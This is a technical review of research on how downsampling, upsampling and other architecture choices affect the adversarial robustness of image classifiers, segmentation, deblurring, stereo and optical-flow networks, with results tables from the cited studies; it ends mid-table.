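Richard Zhang proposed blur pooling in 2019 to make networks less sensitive to small shifts of the image. It applies a fixed blur before a layer skips positions. A simple blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by $\cos^2(\pi f)$, which is small for fast waves but zero only for the fastest, so some aliasing remains. A wider blur reduces aliasing further, but it also weakens the slow waves that the network needs.

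FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, the method that Grabinski and colleagues introduced in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, removes the fast waves completely. For an 8×8 feature map it works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform turns the map into an 8×8 grid of numbers, one for each wave.
2. The layer rearranges this grid so that the slowest waves are in the middle.
3. It keeps the central 4×4 numbers and discards the rest.
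4. An inverse Fourier transform turns these 16 numbers into a 4×4 feature map.

An ordinary convolution could not do this exactly, because it would need an infinitely wide kernel.

Such a sharp cut has a side effect called ringing, in which faint ripples appear beside every edge. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, reduce it with aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP). Before the crop, ASAP multiplies the spectrum in each direction by a Hamming window,

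$$H(n)=\alpha-(1-\alpha)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{25}{46},$$

where $n$ is the position in the rearranged spectrum and $N$ is its length. The window is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.54 at the edge of the crop, so the sudden drop there is about half as large.

The two cosines on eight pixels illustrate how the methods differ. The table gives the share of each wave that reaches the smaller grid:

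| Before skipping | One-cycle wave | Three-cycle wave |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Blur with weights 1, 2, 1 | 85% | 15% |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 73% | 2% |
| FLC pooling | 100% | 0% |
| ASAP | 87% | 0% |

FLC pooling also changes the gradient. Because the layer is linear, the gradient passes back through its transpose, which enlarges the gradient smoothly by padding its spectrum with zeros. Skipping turns the gradient 1, 0, −1, 0 into an equal mix of the fast and slow waves, whereas FLC pooling turns it into the slow wave alone (0.5, 0.35, 0, −0.35, −0.5, −0.35, 0, 0.35). Compared with skipping, the L2 norm falls from 1.41 to 1, but the L1 norm rises from 2 to 2.41. To first order, an L2 attack on this layer therefore raises the loss 29% less, and an L∞ attack raises it 21% more. The effect on a deep network can differ, but this example is a reason not to expect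 the same benefit against both kinds of attack.

### With ordinary training, little changes

Grabinski and colleagues first trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. FLC pooling raised accuracy under PGD from 7.15% to 10.00% at an L∞ budget of only 1/255, and from 6.68% to 11.27% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 95.08% to 94.66%. They concluded that removing aliasing is not enough without adversarial training.

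The ASAP study repeated the comparison with five training runs for each of four architectures. Under APGD, FLC pooling was better than ordinary downsampling for two architectures and worse for the other two, while ASAP was better for three. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 1/255, no network kept more than 1.32% accuracy under APGD with any of the downsampling methods. Both methods improved accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as noise and blur, and ASAP raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 40.80% to 50.76%.

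### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training because it uses only one attack step per image. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes almost perfectly accurate under FGSM while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops towards zero. In Grabinski's experiments, this happened after about 60 to 70 passes through the training data for a Wide ResNet and about 180 for a PreAct-ResNet-18.

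The network has learned to defeat the attack used in training without becoming robust. Suppose, for example, that the loss along the FGSM direction follows $\sin(\pi t)$, where $t$ is the share of the budget used. The loss rises steeply at the start, so FGSM takes the full step to $t=1$, where the loss is back at zero. PGD takes small steps and finds the peak at $t=1/2$, but FGSM training never includes that point.

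Aliasing rose sharply at the moment of collapse, and the perturbations that AutoAttack found shifted to higher frequencies. This was the reason to expect that downsampling without aliasing would help. Grabinski and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and attacked them at the same budget:

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
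| Ordinary | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blur pooling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

Early stopping ends training when accuracy under a PGD attack starts to drop. Wavelet pooling splits each feature map into coarse and fine parts and keeps only the coarse part.

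Gradient masking probably does not explain FLC pooling's 36.69% accuracy. Accuracy under the full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, was less than two points lower than under PGD. Perturbations built on the early-stopped network transferred poorly, leaving accuracy at 80.49%. By contrast, the network with ordinary downsampling clearly shows masking, since FGSM follows its gradient and misses perturbations that PGD finds easily.

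The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Early stopping did badly in this experiment, but in Grabinski's thesis a PreAct-ResNet-18 with FGSM training and early stopping reached 39.76% accuracy under PGD, and 52.43% when a 33% rise in the aliasing measure triggered the stop instead. The training recipes differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that ordinary downsampling can do as well as FLC pooling if training ends in time.

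FLC pooling with FGSM training is faster than PGD training, but its reported robustness is lower. On the same architecture, it reached 38.41% accuracy under attack and took 35 seconds per pass through the data, while PGD training reached 40.35% and took 115 seconds. Grabinski and colleagues label both accuracies as AutoAttack results, but 38.41% is their figure for FLC pooling under the PGD attack. TRADES reached 46.91% and took 219 seconds. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training kept 27.29% accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255, compared with 26.24% for another team's earlier FGSM-trained ResNet-50 and 34.96% for the best PGD-trained one in the comparison.

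### Why did blur pooling not prevent the collapse?

Grabinski and colleagues answer that blurring reduces aliasing but cannot eliminate it. This is plausible, because training can undo a partial reduction. If a blur lets through 15% of a fast wave, the network can restore the wave's full strength by making the weights that respond to it about seven times larger. But later layers cannot restore a wave that FLC pooling has removed.

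One of their own experiments counts against this answer. They gave FLC pooling a second path that downsampled the feature map in the ordinary way, with aliasing, and added the result to FLC pooling's output. If leftover aliasing caused the collapse, this network should have collapsed too, but its accuracy under PGD was 38.30%, practically the same as the 38.41% without the extra path. A version that added only the high frequencies, also downsampled in the ordinary way, reached 38.02%.

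So a network can alias and still avoid catastrophic overfitting. Avoiding it may require a path that carries low frequencies intact, which blur pooling does not provide because it weakens them along with the high frequencies. The difference could also be due to chance, since some networks collapse in one training run and not in the next.

### Repeated training runs

The ASAP study used three training runs per network, again with FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures are mean accuracy under PGD, with the standard deviation:

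| Network | Ordinary | FLC pooling | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14% ± 14.88 | 32.23% ± 0.68 | 32.65% ± 0.59 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 23.36% ± 16.35 | 29.69% ± 11.81 | 37.62% ± 0.24 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 32.52% ± 0.35 | 33.15% ± 0.19 | 33.20% ± 0.14 |

The PreAct-ResNet-18 with ordinary downsampling fell to 0.16% in the first study but did not collapse here, and FLC pooling's advantage shrank from 38 points to 0.6. Both studies report the same number of passes through the data, batch size and peak learning rate, so whether a plain network collapses evidently depends on finer details or on chance.

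The wide spreads for the other two ordinary networks suggest that some runs collapsed and others did not. FLC pooling also has a wide spread on the Wide ResNet, so it probably collapsed in at least one run. ASAP was stable on all three architectures, although three runs each is a small sample. Three of the four researchers who developed FLC pooling ran this later test, so it is not an independent replication.

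### Removing aliasing from ReLU and max pooling

Nonlinear functions can cause aliasing too, because they create new frequencies, some of which may be too high for the grid to represent. Squaring a cosine, for example, doubles its frequency, because $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos2\theta$. A polynomial of degree $d$ can multiply the highest frequency by up to $d$. ReLU is not a polynomial, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba approximate it by one of degree 4, with an error below 1% on normally distributed inputs. They therefore enlarge and blur the feature map before the ReLU, to make room for the new frequencies, and shrink it again afterwards.

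They also change the ReLU to a quantile ReLU, which shifts each channel upwards, if necessary, so that at least 60% of its values stay above zero. This limits how much of the signal the function can cut off. For max pooling, they blur the feature map, take the maximum at every position, and blur again before skipping positions.

With ordinary training, these changes had a much larger effect than FLC pooling. A modified ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept 61.67% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 2/255, compared with 11.73% for the unchanged network. At 8/255, the modified network's accuracy was only 5.65%. The changes also lowered clean accuracy, from 93.63% to 87.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.61% to 48.53% on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs.

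They then combined PGD training at an L∞ budget with anti-aliasing in the first two of the network's five blocks. At the largest budget in their tests, accuracy under PGD was as follows:

| Network and dataset | L∞, PGD training | L∞, with anti-aliasing | L2, PGD training | L2, with anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 29.90% | 28.90% | 33.74% | 37.07% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 9.51% | 7.92% | 20.61% | 33.62% |
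| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.08% | 39.50% | 22.28% | 38.29% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 18.75% | 15.48% | 26.29% | 47.10% |

In all four cases, anti-aliasing made the classifier more robust to L2 attacks and slightly less robust to L∞ attacks, except at the smallest L∞ budget, where it made little difference or helped a little. This fits the calculation that averaging before skipping shrinks the gradient's L2 norm but not its L1 norm.

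The L2 gains need to be tested against stronger attacks before anyone relies on them. For the ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, quadrupling the L2 budget lowered accuracy under PGD only from 54.98% to 47.10%. Such a small drop can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only FGSM and PGD, with the software's default settings except for the budget and number of steps.

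They argue that gradient masking is impossible here because their layers are differentiable and behave the same way in training and testing, so a network with bad gradients could not have trained. The argument fails because training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. The FGSM-trained network with 90.81% clean accuracy trained well despite a misleading input gradient, as did the classifiers with a denoising front end.

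### Better features or a better training attack?

FLC pooling could help FGSM training in two ways. The network might learn better features, which rely less on fine patterns that an attacker can exploit. Or the smoother gradient might help FGSM produce better perturbations for training, which would prevent the network from learning to resist only single-step attacks.

Better features may account for a few points of FLC pooling's gains, but not for a rise from 0% to 37%. If they were the main reason, FLC pooling should help whatever the training method, including in runs where nothing collapses, but the gains in such cases are small. Results with ordinary training were mixed, and the PreAct-ResNet-18 that did not collapse gained only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, where none of the FGSM-trained networks collapsed, FLC pooling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.13% to 15.40%. Xu and colleagues found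 similarly small gains from removing a stride, which also avoids some aliasing. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's PGD-trained networks, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy at the largest L∞ budget.

Preventing collapse accounts for most of that rise, but it is less clear that a better gradient prevents the collapse. FLC pooling does not make FGSM a stronger attack in general. On ImageNet, ordinarily trained ResNet-50s kept 59.05% accuracy under FGSM with FLC pooling and 36.00% without it, although APGD left less than 1% in both cases. FGSM therefore missed more successful perturbations on the network with the smoother gradient. The version of FLC pooling with the extra aliased path also fits the gradient explanation poorly, because that path adds the uneven gradient of ordinary downsampling to the smooth one, and the network still did not collapse.

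An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only the gradient that FGSM uses in training. The network would keep its ordinary strided layers, and its weights would be updated with the true gradient. The backward pass would replace each subsampling step with the transpose of FLC pooling only when computing the perturbations. If the collapse disappeared, the smoother gradient would be enough to prevent it. The reverse experiment would train a network with FLC pooling on perturbations computed with the uneven gradient of ordinary downsampling. If that network still resisted collapse, its features would explain the resistance. Each experiment would need many training runs, since the same architecture has collapsed in one study and not in another.

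## Does the way a network upsamples change how it behaves under attack?

Larger kernels in the upsampling layers make segmentation and deblurring networks somewhat more resistant to short attacks. In segmentation, most of that advantage disappears under longer attacks. In optical flow, one team partly blamed upsampling for a severe weakness, but later experiments traced it mainly to a different layer.

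### Why decoders are a different problem

An encoder has to discard spatial frequencies that are too high for its smaller feature maps to represent. A decoder enlarges its feature maps, which lets them hold higher frequencies. Segmentation and image restoration need those frequencies for sharp boundaries and fine texture, but the low-resolution features don't contain them. The network has to supply them, either from patterns it learned in training or, in a U-Net, from the encoder's larger feature maps.

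Blurring works less well in a decoder than in an encoder because it removes sharp edges along with false detail. The segmentation network PSPNet, for example, upsamples by bilinear interpolation. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper note in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (2023) that PSPNet's predictions smooth over object edges and often miss thin parts.

### What each method does to the spectrum

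The simplest way to double the length of a row is to insert a zero after every value. Suppose the row holds $N$ values $a_r$ with Fourier coefficients $A_u$. Value $r$ moves to position $2r$ in a row of length $2N$, so the new coefficients are

$$A^{\text{up}}_u=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}a_r\exp\!\left(-2\pi j\,\frac{u\cdot 2r}{2N}\right)=\tfrac12A_u .$$

The new row has twice as many frequencies, but $A_u$ repeats after $N$ of them, so the spectrum appears twice, once in its proper place and once as a false copy at higher frequencies. In two dimensions there are three false copies.

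Interpolation and transposed convolution both amount to inserting zeros and then applying a filter, which weakens the copies to different degrees. The one-cycle row 1, 0, −1, 0 from the earlier examples has the three-cycle wave as its false copy on eight positions.

| Method | Result | True wave | False wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 92% | 38% |
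| Linear interpolation | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| A suitable 7-wide kernel | 1, 0.63, 0, −0.63, −1, −0.63, 0, 0.63 | 94% | 6% |
| Ideal | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 100% | 0% |

The linear version here keeps the old values and inserts the mean of each neighbouring pair between them. The usual half-pixel version passes less of both waves, 79% of one and 6% of the other. The 7-wide kernel has weights −1, 0, 9, 16, 9, 0 and −1, each divided by 16. A wider kernel can come closer to the ideal result, but reaching it requires padding the spectrum with zeros, as the backward pass of FLC pooling does.

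Pixel shuffle fills the gaps with values from other channels instead of zeros or averages. In two dimensions, it interleaves four feature maps into one map of twice the width and height. The result can be smooth if the four maps fit together, but if one holds 1 everywhere and the others hold 0.8, a featureless area turns into a grid. A 1×1 convolution followed immediately by pixel shuffle, as in the deblurring network NAFNet, is equivalent to a stride-2 transposed convolution with a 2×2 kernel.

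A transposed convolution learns its filter, so it can add detail that fixed interpolation cannot. It can also produce the same grid pattern in the features that a strided convolution leaves in the gradient, because some output positions receive more contributions than others. This unevenness matters less with larger kernels. With stride 2, a 3×3 kernel contributes to each output position one to four times, while an 11×11 kernel contributes 25 to 36 times. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore expected large kernels to produce fewer artifacts, but only up to a limit, since very large kernels are hard to train.

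Agnihotri and colleagues argue that a network learns to compensate for its upsampling artifacts on ordinary images, and that an attack can bring them back. For example, if a perturbation raises one of two interleaved channels by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, pixel shuffle turns the difference into a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, the highest frequency the grid can represent. Images deblurred under attack contain such grid patterns, and their spectra have repeated peaks. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that removing the artifacts would make the network harder to fool.

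### Large kernels in segmentation

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the idea on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 types of object plus background. They used a U-Net-style network with a ConvNeXt encoder and changed only how the decoder upsampled. The larger kernels had a 3×3 kernel running in parallel to preserve local detail. The attacks were FGSM and SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation, both with a budget of 8/255. The supplement to *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* extends the attack to 100 steps. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

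| Upsampling | Clean | FGSM | SegPGD, 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed, 2×2 | 78.34 | 47.02 | 23.06 | 5.54 | 3.50 |
| Transposed, 3×3 | 78.45 | 47.33 | 23.37 | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| Transposed, 11×11 plus 3×3 | 79.33 | 51.25 | 27.49 | 7.08 | 3.77 |
| Pixel shuffle | 78.54 | 46.67 | 23.08 | 6.69 | 4.80 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 78.40 | 46.08 | 22.82 | 7.65 | 5.40 |

The large kernel led the 2×2 kernel by more than four points under FGSM and three-step SegPGD, but by only 1.5 points after 20 steps and 0.3 after 100. From 40 steps on, it scored below the 3×3 kernel, pixel shuffle and nearest-neighbour. By then the scores hardly distinguish the networks. With 21 classes, a network that labelled every pixel as background would score up to 4.8%.

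This pattern suggests that the large kernel mostly slows the attack. It could still make the network slightly harder to fool at smaller budgets, where a long attack would leave more predictions correct. At a budget of 1/255, the large kernel scored 58.04% and the 2×2 kernel 53.54%, but that test used only FGSM.

The spectra don't predict the ranking either. Nearest-neighbour upsampling lets through more of the false wave than linear interpolation does, yet after 100 attack steps it beat every transposed convolution in the study, including those with kernels as large as 31×31.

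The exact size of the gain is also uncertain. Under FGSM at 8/255, a 7×7 kernel alone scored 49.24%, but adding the parallel 3×3 kernel lowered this to 47.10%, about the same as the 2×2 kernel. Across nine kernel sizes, the parallel kernel helped four times and hurt five times, which looks like variation between training runs. But every network with a kernel of 9×9 or larger beat the 2×2 kernel, so the general trend under FGSM is more reliable than the lead of any particular size.

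Most of the networks had ordinary training. Agnihotri and colleagues also trained some with adversarial examples in half of each batch:

| Training | Upsampling | Clean | FGSM | SegPGD, 3 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2×2 | 78.57 | 52.45 | 26.59 | 7.60 |
| FGSM | 11×11 plus 3×3 | 79.57 | 52.15 | 30.37 | 9.40 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 2×2 | 75.33 | 58.57 | 29.38 | 9.39 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 11×11 plus 3×3 | 75.90 | 63.02 | 33.50 | 10.77 |

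The large kernel still led by 1.8 and 1.4 points after 20 steps. But none of these networks was robust at 8/255, so the results provide little evidence of how upsampling would affect a robust network.

### Is it the upsampling or the larger network?

A larger kernel adds weights and lets the decoder use more of the surrounding context, which might help anywhere in the network. As a control, Agnihotri and colleagues enlarged the decoder's ordinary convolutions instead of its upsampling kernels. With 2×2 upsampling, mIoU under FGSM at 8/255 fell from 47.02% with the original 3×3 blocks to 42.04% with 7×7 blocks and 37.91% with 11×11 plus 3×3 blocks. After 20 SegPGD steps, the corresponding figures were 5.54%, 3.20% and 2.21%. They concluded that larger kernels help only in the upsampling step.

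The control makes it unlikely that extra weights alone explain the gain, but it doesn't isolate kernel size. The larger blocks were ConvNeXt-style, with a different normalization, activation function and arrangement of channels from the ResNet-style 3×3 blocks. Among the ConvNeXt-style blocks, plain 7×7 and 11×11 kernels scored almost the same under FGSM (42.04% and 42.33%), so much of the fall may come from the change of block.

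The encoder mattered more than the upsampling method in these tests. With small upsampling kernels, replacing a ResNet-50 encoder with ConvNeXt raised mIoU under the same FGSM attack from 32.60% to about 47%, partly because clean accuracy was ten points higher.

### Deblurring and stereo depth

The gains were larger in image deblurring. Agnihotri and colleagues replaced pixel shuffle in two restoration networks, NAFNet and the transformer Restormer, and trained them on GoPro, a dataset of 3,214 blurred photographs with sharp originals. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For brightness values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error MSE, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$. A PSNR of 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range, and 40 dB to 1%.

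The attack was CosPGD, a version of PGD for networks that make a prediction at every pixel, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network and upsampling | Clean | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFNet, pixel shuffle | 32.87 | 8.67 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet, 3×3 | 31.02 | 6.15 | 5.87 |
| NAFNet, 7×7 plus 3×3 | 31.12 | 14.54 | 9.06 |
| NAFNet, 11×11 plus 3×3 | 30.77 | 14.34 | 9.54 |
| Restormer, pixel shuffle | 31.99 | 11.36 | 7.59 |
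| Restormer, 7×7 plus 3×3 | 29.51 | 13.69 | 10.16 |
| Restormer, 11×11 plus 3×3 | 29.44 | 14.65 | 11.48 |

Unlike in segmentation, a lead of nearly 4 dB remained after 20 steps, though that was the longest attack run. The images were still badly damaged. For NAFNet, the typical error fell from about 51% of the brightness range with pixel shuffle to 33%. A uniform mid-grey image can't be wrong by more than half the range at any pixel, so it scores at least 6 dB, which is more than the attacked NAFNet with pixel shuffle.

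The large kernels lower performance on clean images by about 2 to 2.5 dB. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that one reason is a mismatch with the encoders, which still downsample with the reverse of pixel shuffle. Restormer with 3×3 kernels reached only 9.68 dB on clean images, so it evidently failed to train properly and isn't a useful baseline.

Robustness did not rise steadily with kernel size. Pixel shuffle in NAFNet is equivalent to a 2×2 kernel, and replacing it with a 3×3 kernel lowered the score after five steps. That fits the argument about uneven overlap, since 2×2 kernels with stride 2 don't overlap.

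Large kernels also helped against random noise. Under Gaussian noise, NAFNet scored 13.65 dB with the 11×11 kernel and 4.85 dB with pixel shuffle. The large kernel did slightly worse after changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. It may therefore work partly by suppressing fine noise of any kind.

FGSM training removed most of the large kernels' advantage. After 20 steps of PGD, the FGSM-trained NAFNet scored 12.73 dB with pixel shuffle, 13.31 with 7×7 plus 3×3, and 10.92 with 11×11 plus 3×3, the lowest of the four versions. Both large kernels scored below pixel shuffle and the 3×3 kernel on structural similarity, which compares local patterns instead of individual pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that these networks probably needed longer training. Training changed the result more than upsampling did, raising the pixel shuffle score from 5.95 to 12.73 dB.

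In stereo vision, the effect nearly vanished. A stereo network estimates disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the left and right camera images, from which software can calculate depth. Agnihotri and colleagues enlarged the transposed convolutions in STTR-light, a transformer for this task, and measured the average error in pixels:

| Kernel | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
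| 3×3 | 0.493 | 4.08 |
| 7×7 | 0.487 | 4.29 |
| 7×7 plus 3×3 | 0.479 | 4.05 |
| 11×11 plus 3×3 | 0.512 | 4.03 |

The best large kernel reduced the error under attack by about 1%, and a 7×7 kernel without the parallel 3×3 increased it by 5%.

### Did upsampling make optical flow networks vulnerable?

Optical flow is the motion of each pixel between two frames of a video. In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that estimate it with an adversarial patch, a small disc pasted into both frames. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch freely but can't change any others. Ranjan and colleagues optimised each patch over many frames, positions, rotations and sizes to reverse the predicted direction of motion.

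Adversarial patches greatly increased the errors of two encoder-decoder networks, FlowNetC and FlowNet2. Even a patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled FlowNetC's error, and the damage extended far beyond the patch. Three spatial pyramid networks, which first estimate motion at a coarse resolution and then refine it, were hardly affected. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder design was more vulnerable.

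The Zero-Flow test shows how a patch affects the inside of an optical flow network. The patch is pasted into an image of random noise, and the same image is used as both frames, so the correct motion is zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the encoder spread the patch's influence across the image, and the transposed convolutions in the decoder strongly amplified it. Checkerboard patterns also appeared after the transposed convolutions.

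The checkerboards are weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. PWC-Net, one of the pyramid networks, had the same amplification and checkerboards, with or without the patch, yet the patch barely affected its final estimates.

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, offered a counterexample to the encoder-decoder explanation. FlowNetS has the same general design as FlowNetC but no correlation layer, the layer that compares features from one frame with features at different positions in the other. It proved fairly robust. The table gives each network's average endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the predicted and correct motion, before and after an attack with a patch 102 pixels wide:

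| Network | Design | Ranjan and colleagues | Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.56 → 82.41 | 11.50 → 52.66 |
| FlowNetS | Encoder-decoder | – | 14.33 → 17.35 |
| FlowNet2 | Stack of encoder-decoders | 11.90 → 38.57 | 10.07 → 12.40 |
| SpyNet | Pyramid | 20.26 → 21.22 | 24.26 → 27.47 |
| PWC-Net | Pyramid | 11.03 → 11.86 | 12.55 → 18.08 |
| RAFT | Repeated refinement | – | 5.86 → 8.48 |

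Ranjan and colleagues placed the patch at random, while Schrodi and colleagues chose the worst position in each image. The results for FlowNet2 also differ because Ranjan and colleagues mistakenly scaled the inputs of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently than in training. When Schrodi and colleagues repeated the attack with both scalings, the correct one reduced FlowNet2's error under attack from 27.59 to 12.40, but FlowNetC remained highly vulnerable.

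### The correlation layer and its field of view

Schrodi and colleagues then found that the damage passes through FlowNetC's correlation layer. They ran the network with a harmless patch of random noise and saved its internal values. They then ran it with an adversarial patch in the same place, but replaced one layer's output with the saved values. Without a replacement, the error was 25.95. Replacing the correlation layer's output reduced it to 12.67, whereas replacing the output of a convolution that bypasses this layer raised it to 28.36.

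The adversarial patches contained repeating patterns, which give the correlation layer many equally good matches and no way to identify the correct one. This is a form of the aperture problem, the difficulty of determining motion seen through a small opening. FlowNetC is especially prone to it because each feature it compares depends on only 31×31 pixels, so features inside a large patch contain only the pattern. The corresponding areas are 106×106 pixels in RAFT and 631×631 in PWC-Net, which usually include some of the patch's surroundings.

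If this explanation is right, an attacker should not need gradients. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of black and white vertical stripes by hand. At the worst position, a disc 102 pixels wide raised FlowNetC's error from 11.50 to 46.12, almost as much as an optimised patch.

They also changed the architecture in both directions:

- They gave FlowNetC a deeper encoder, which increased the area behind each feature to 103×103 pixels. The striped disc now raised its error only from 9.95 to 13.08. They kept the decoder but also adopted RAFT's better training procedure.
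- They gave RAFT the shallow encoder from FlowNetC and removed a second encoder that supplies context. Its error at the worst position rose from 8.69 to 19.12. Either change alone raised it only to about 10.

The RAFT experiment is the stronger evidence because it used RAFT's training procedure throughout. Among FlowNetC variants with encoders of different depths, errors under attack also fell as the receptive field of each feature grew.

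Upsampling may still make the problem worse. Schrodi and colleagues accept that the decoder can amplify a disturbance that starts in the correlation layer. Neither team replaced FlowNetC's transposed convolutions with another upsampling method, which would have shown how much those convolutions contribute.

The deeper encoder protects against patches with repeating patterns but not against every attack. Schrodi and colleagues also added small perturbations to whole images, with an L∞ budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and greatly increased the error of every network they attacked, including the modified FlowNetC. A targeted version of the attack could make networks predict a motion field shaped like the number 42.

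### Different attacks favour different designs

The ranking of flow networks almost reverses when the attacker changes the whole image instead of a patch. Schmalfuss and colleagues (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, compared the two using perturbations that each had to work on many images. The whole-image perturbation had an L2 limit equivalent to an average change of 0.5% of the colour range. They measured how far the predicted motion shifted, in pixels, without comparing it with the correct motion:

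| Network | Patch | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.76 | 3.52 |
| GMA | 0.95 | 3.81 |
| FlowNet2 | 0.99 | 3.29 |
| PWC-Net | 1.37 | 2.99 |
| SpyNet | 1.38 | 2.25 |

When Schmalfuss and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each pair of frames, RAFT and the related network GMA were the most accurate but again the least robust. SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate. They interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A network that ignores fine detail gives an attacker less to exploit but also misses small motions.

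Recent benchmarks cover many more networks. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 trained flow models with nine attacks and 23 types of image damage, and found that the models most accurate on standard tests were not reliable. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested nine flow networks on 20 types of damage but no attacks. Gaussian noise shifted RAFT's predictions by 7.43 pixels on average and FlowNet2's by 1.33, while rain shifted FlowNet2's by 63.71 pixels and the transformer GMFlow's by 8.60. No type of architecture was best against every type of damage. More accurate networks tended to be slightly more stable overall, which is the opposite of the trend under attack.

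Performing well on unfamiliar data is different from withstanding attack. *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, 2025) compared 20 models on six datasets and found that designs with several scales and no attention layers performed best when the dataset changed. All these benchmarks compare complete networks, which differ in size, training and matching method as well as in upsampling, so we can't tell from them how much the upsampling layer contributes.

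Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues (2025) designed *DispBench* to be the standard robustness benchmark that stereo depth estimation had lacked. Attacks on optical flow networks have become more practical. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that prepares many adversarial examples in advance and then displays suitable ones in real time, without modifying the system under attack.

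## Which other design choices make an adversarially trained classifier more robust?

Smooth activation functions, a deep, narrow network with a small last stage, and overlapping convolutions at the input have each raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by several percentage points. Kernel size and padding matter much less under adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, extra training data has helped far more than any of these choices.

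### What a fair comparison needs

Two architectures can be compared fairly only if they are trained with the same recipe and data, are about the same size, and are tested with the same strong attack. The recipe alone can affect robustness more than most differences in design. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, list results for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, from four research groups including their own. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 36.56% to 44.04%.

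A network's size can mean its parameter count or its amount of computation, and one can change without the other because a convolution reuses each weight at every position. In a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, each weight takes part in 1,024 multiplications per image in the first stage, which works on 32×32 feature maps, but only 64 in the last stage, which works on 8×8 maps. Moving weights to earlier stages therefore increases computation while keeping the parameter count the same.

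When training stops also affects robustness, because adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measured a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack at 49.18% at its best checkpoint and 46.06% at the end of training. Their improved architecture was only 0.85 points better than this network when both were at their best checkpoints.

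### Smooth activation functions

The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which uses gradients both to produce the training examples and to update the weights.

To test the idea, they kept ReLU in the forward pass of a ResNet-50 and replaced only its derivative. The replacement came from parametric softplus,

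$$f(z)=\frac1\alpha\log\big(1+e^{\alpha z}\big),\qquad f'(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha z}},$$

with $\alpha=10$, which follows ReLU closely but has a derivative that rises gradually. They trained on ImageNet with one attack step per image and tested with 200-step PGD, both at a budget of 4/255:

| Where training used the smooth derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
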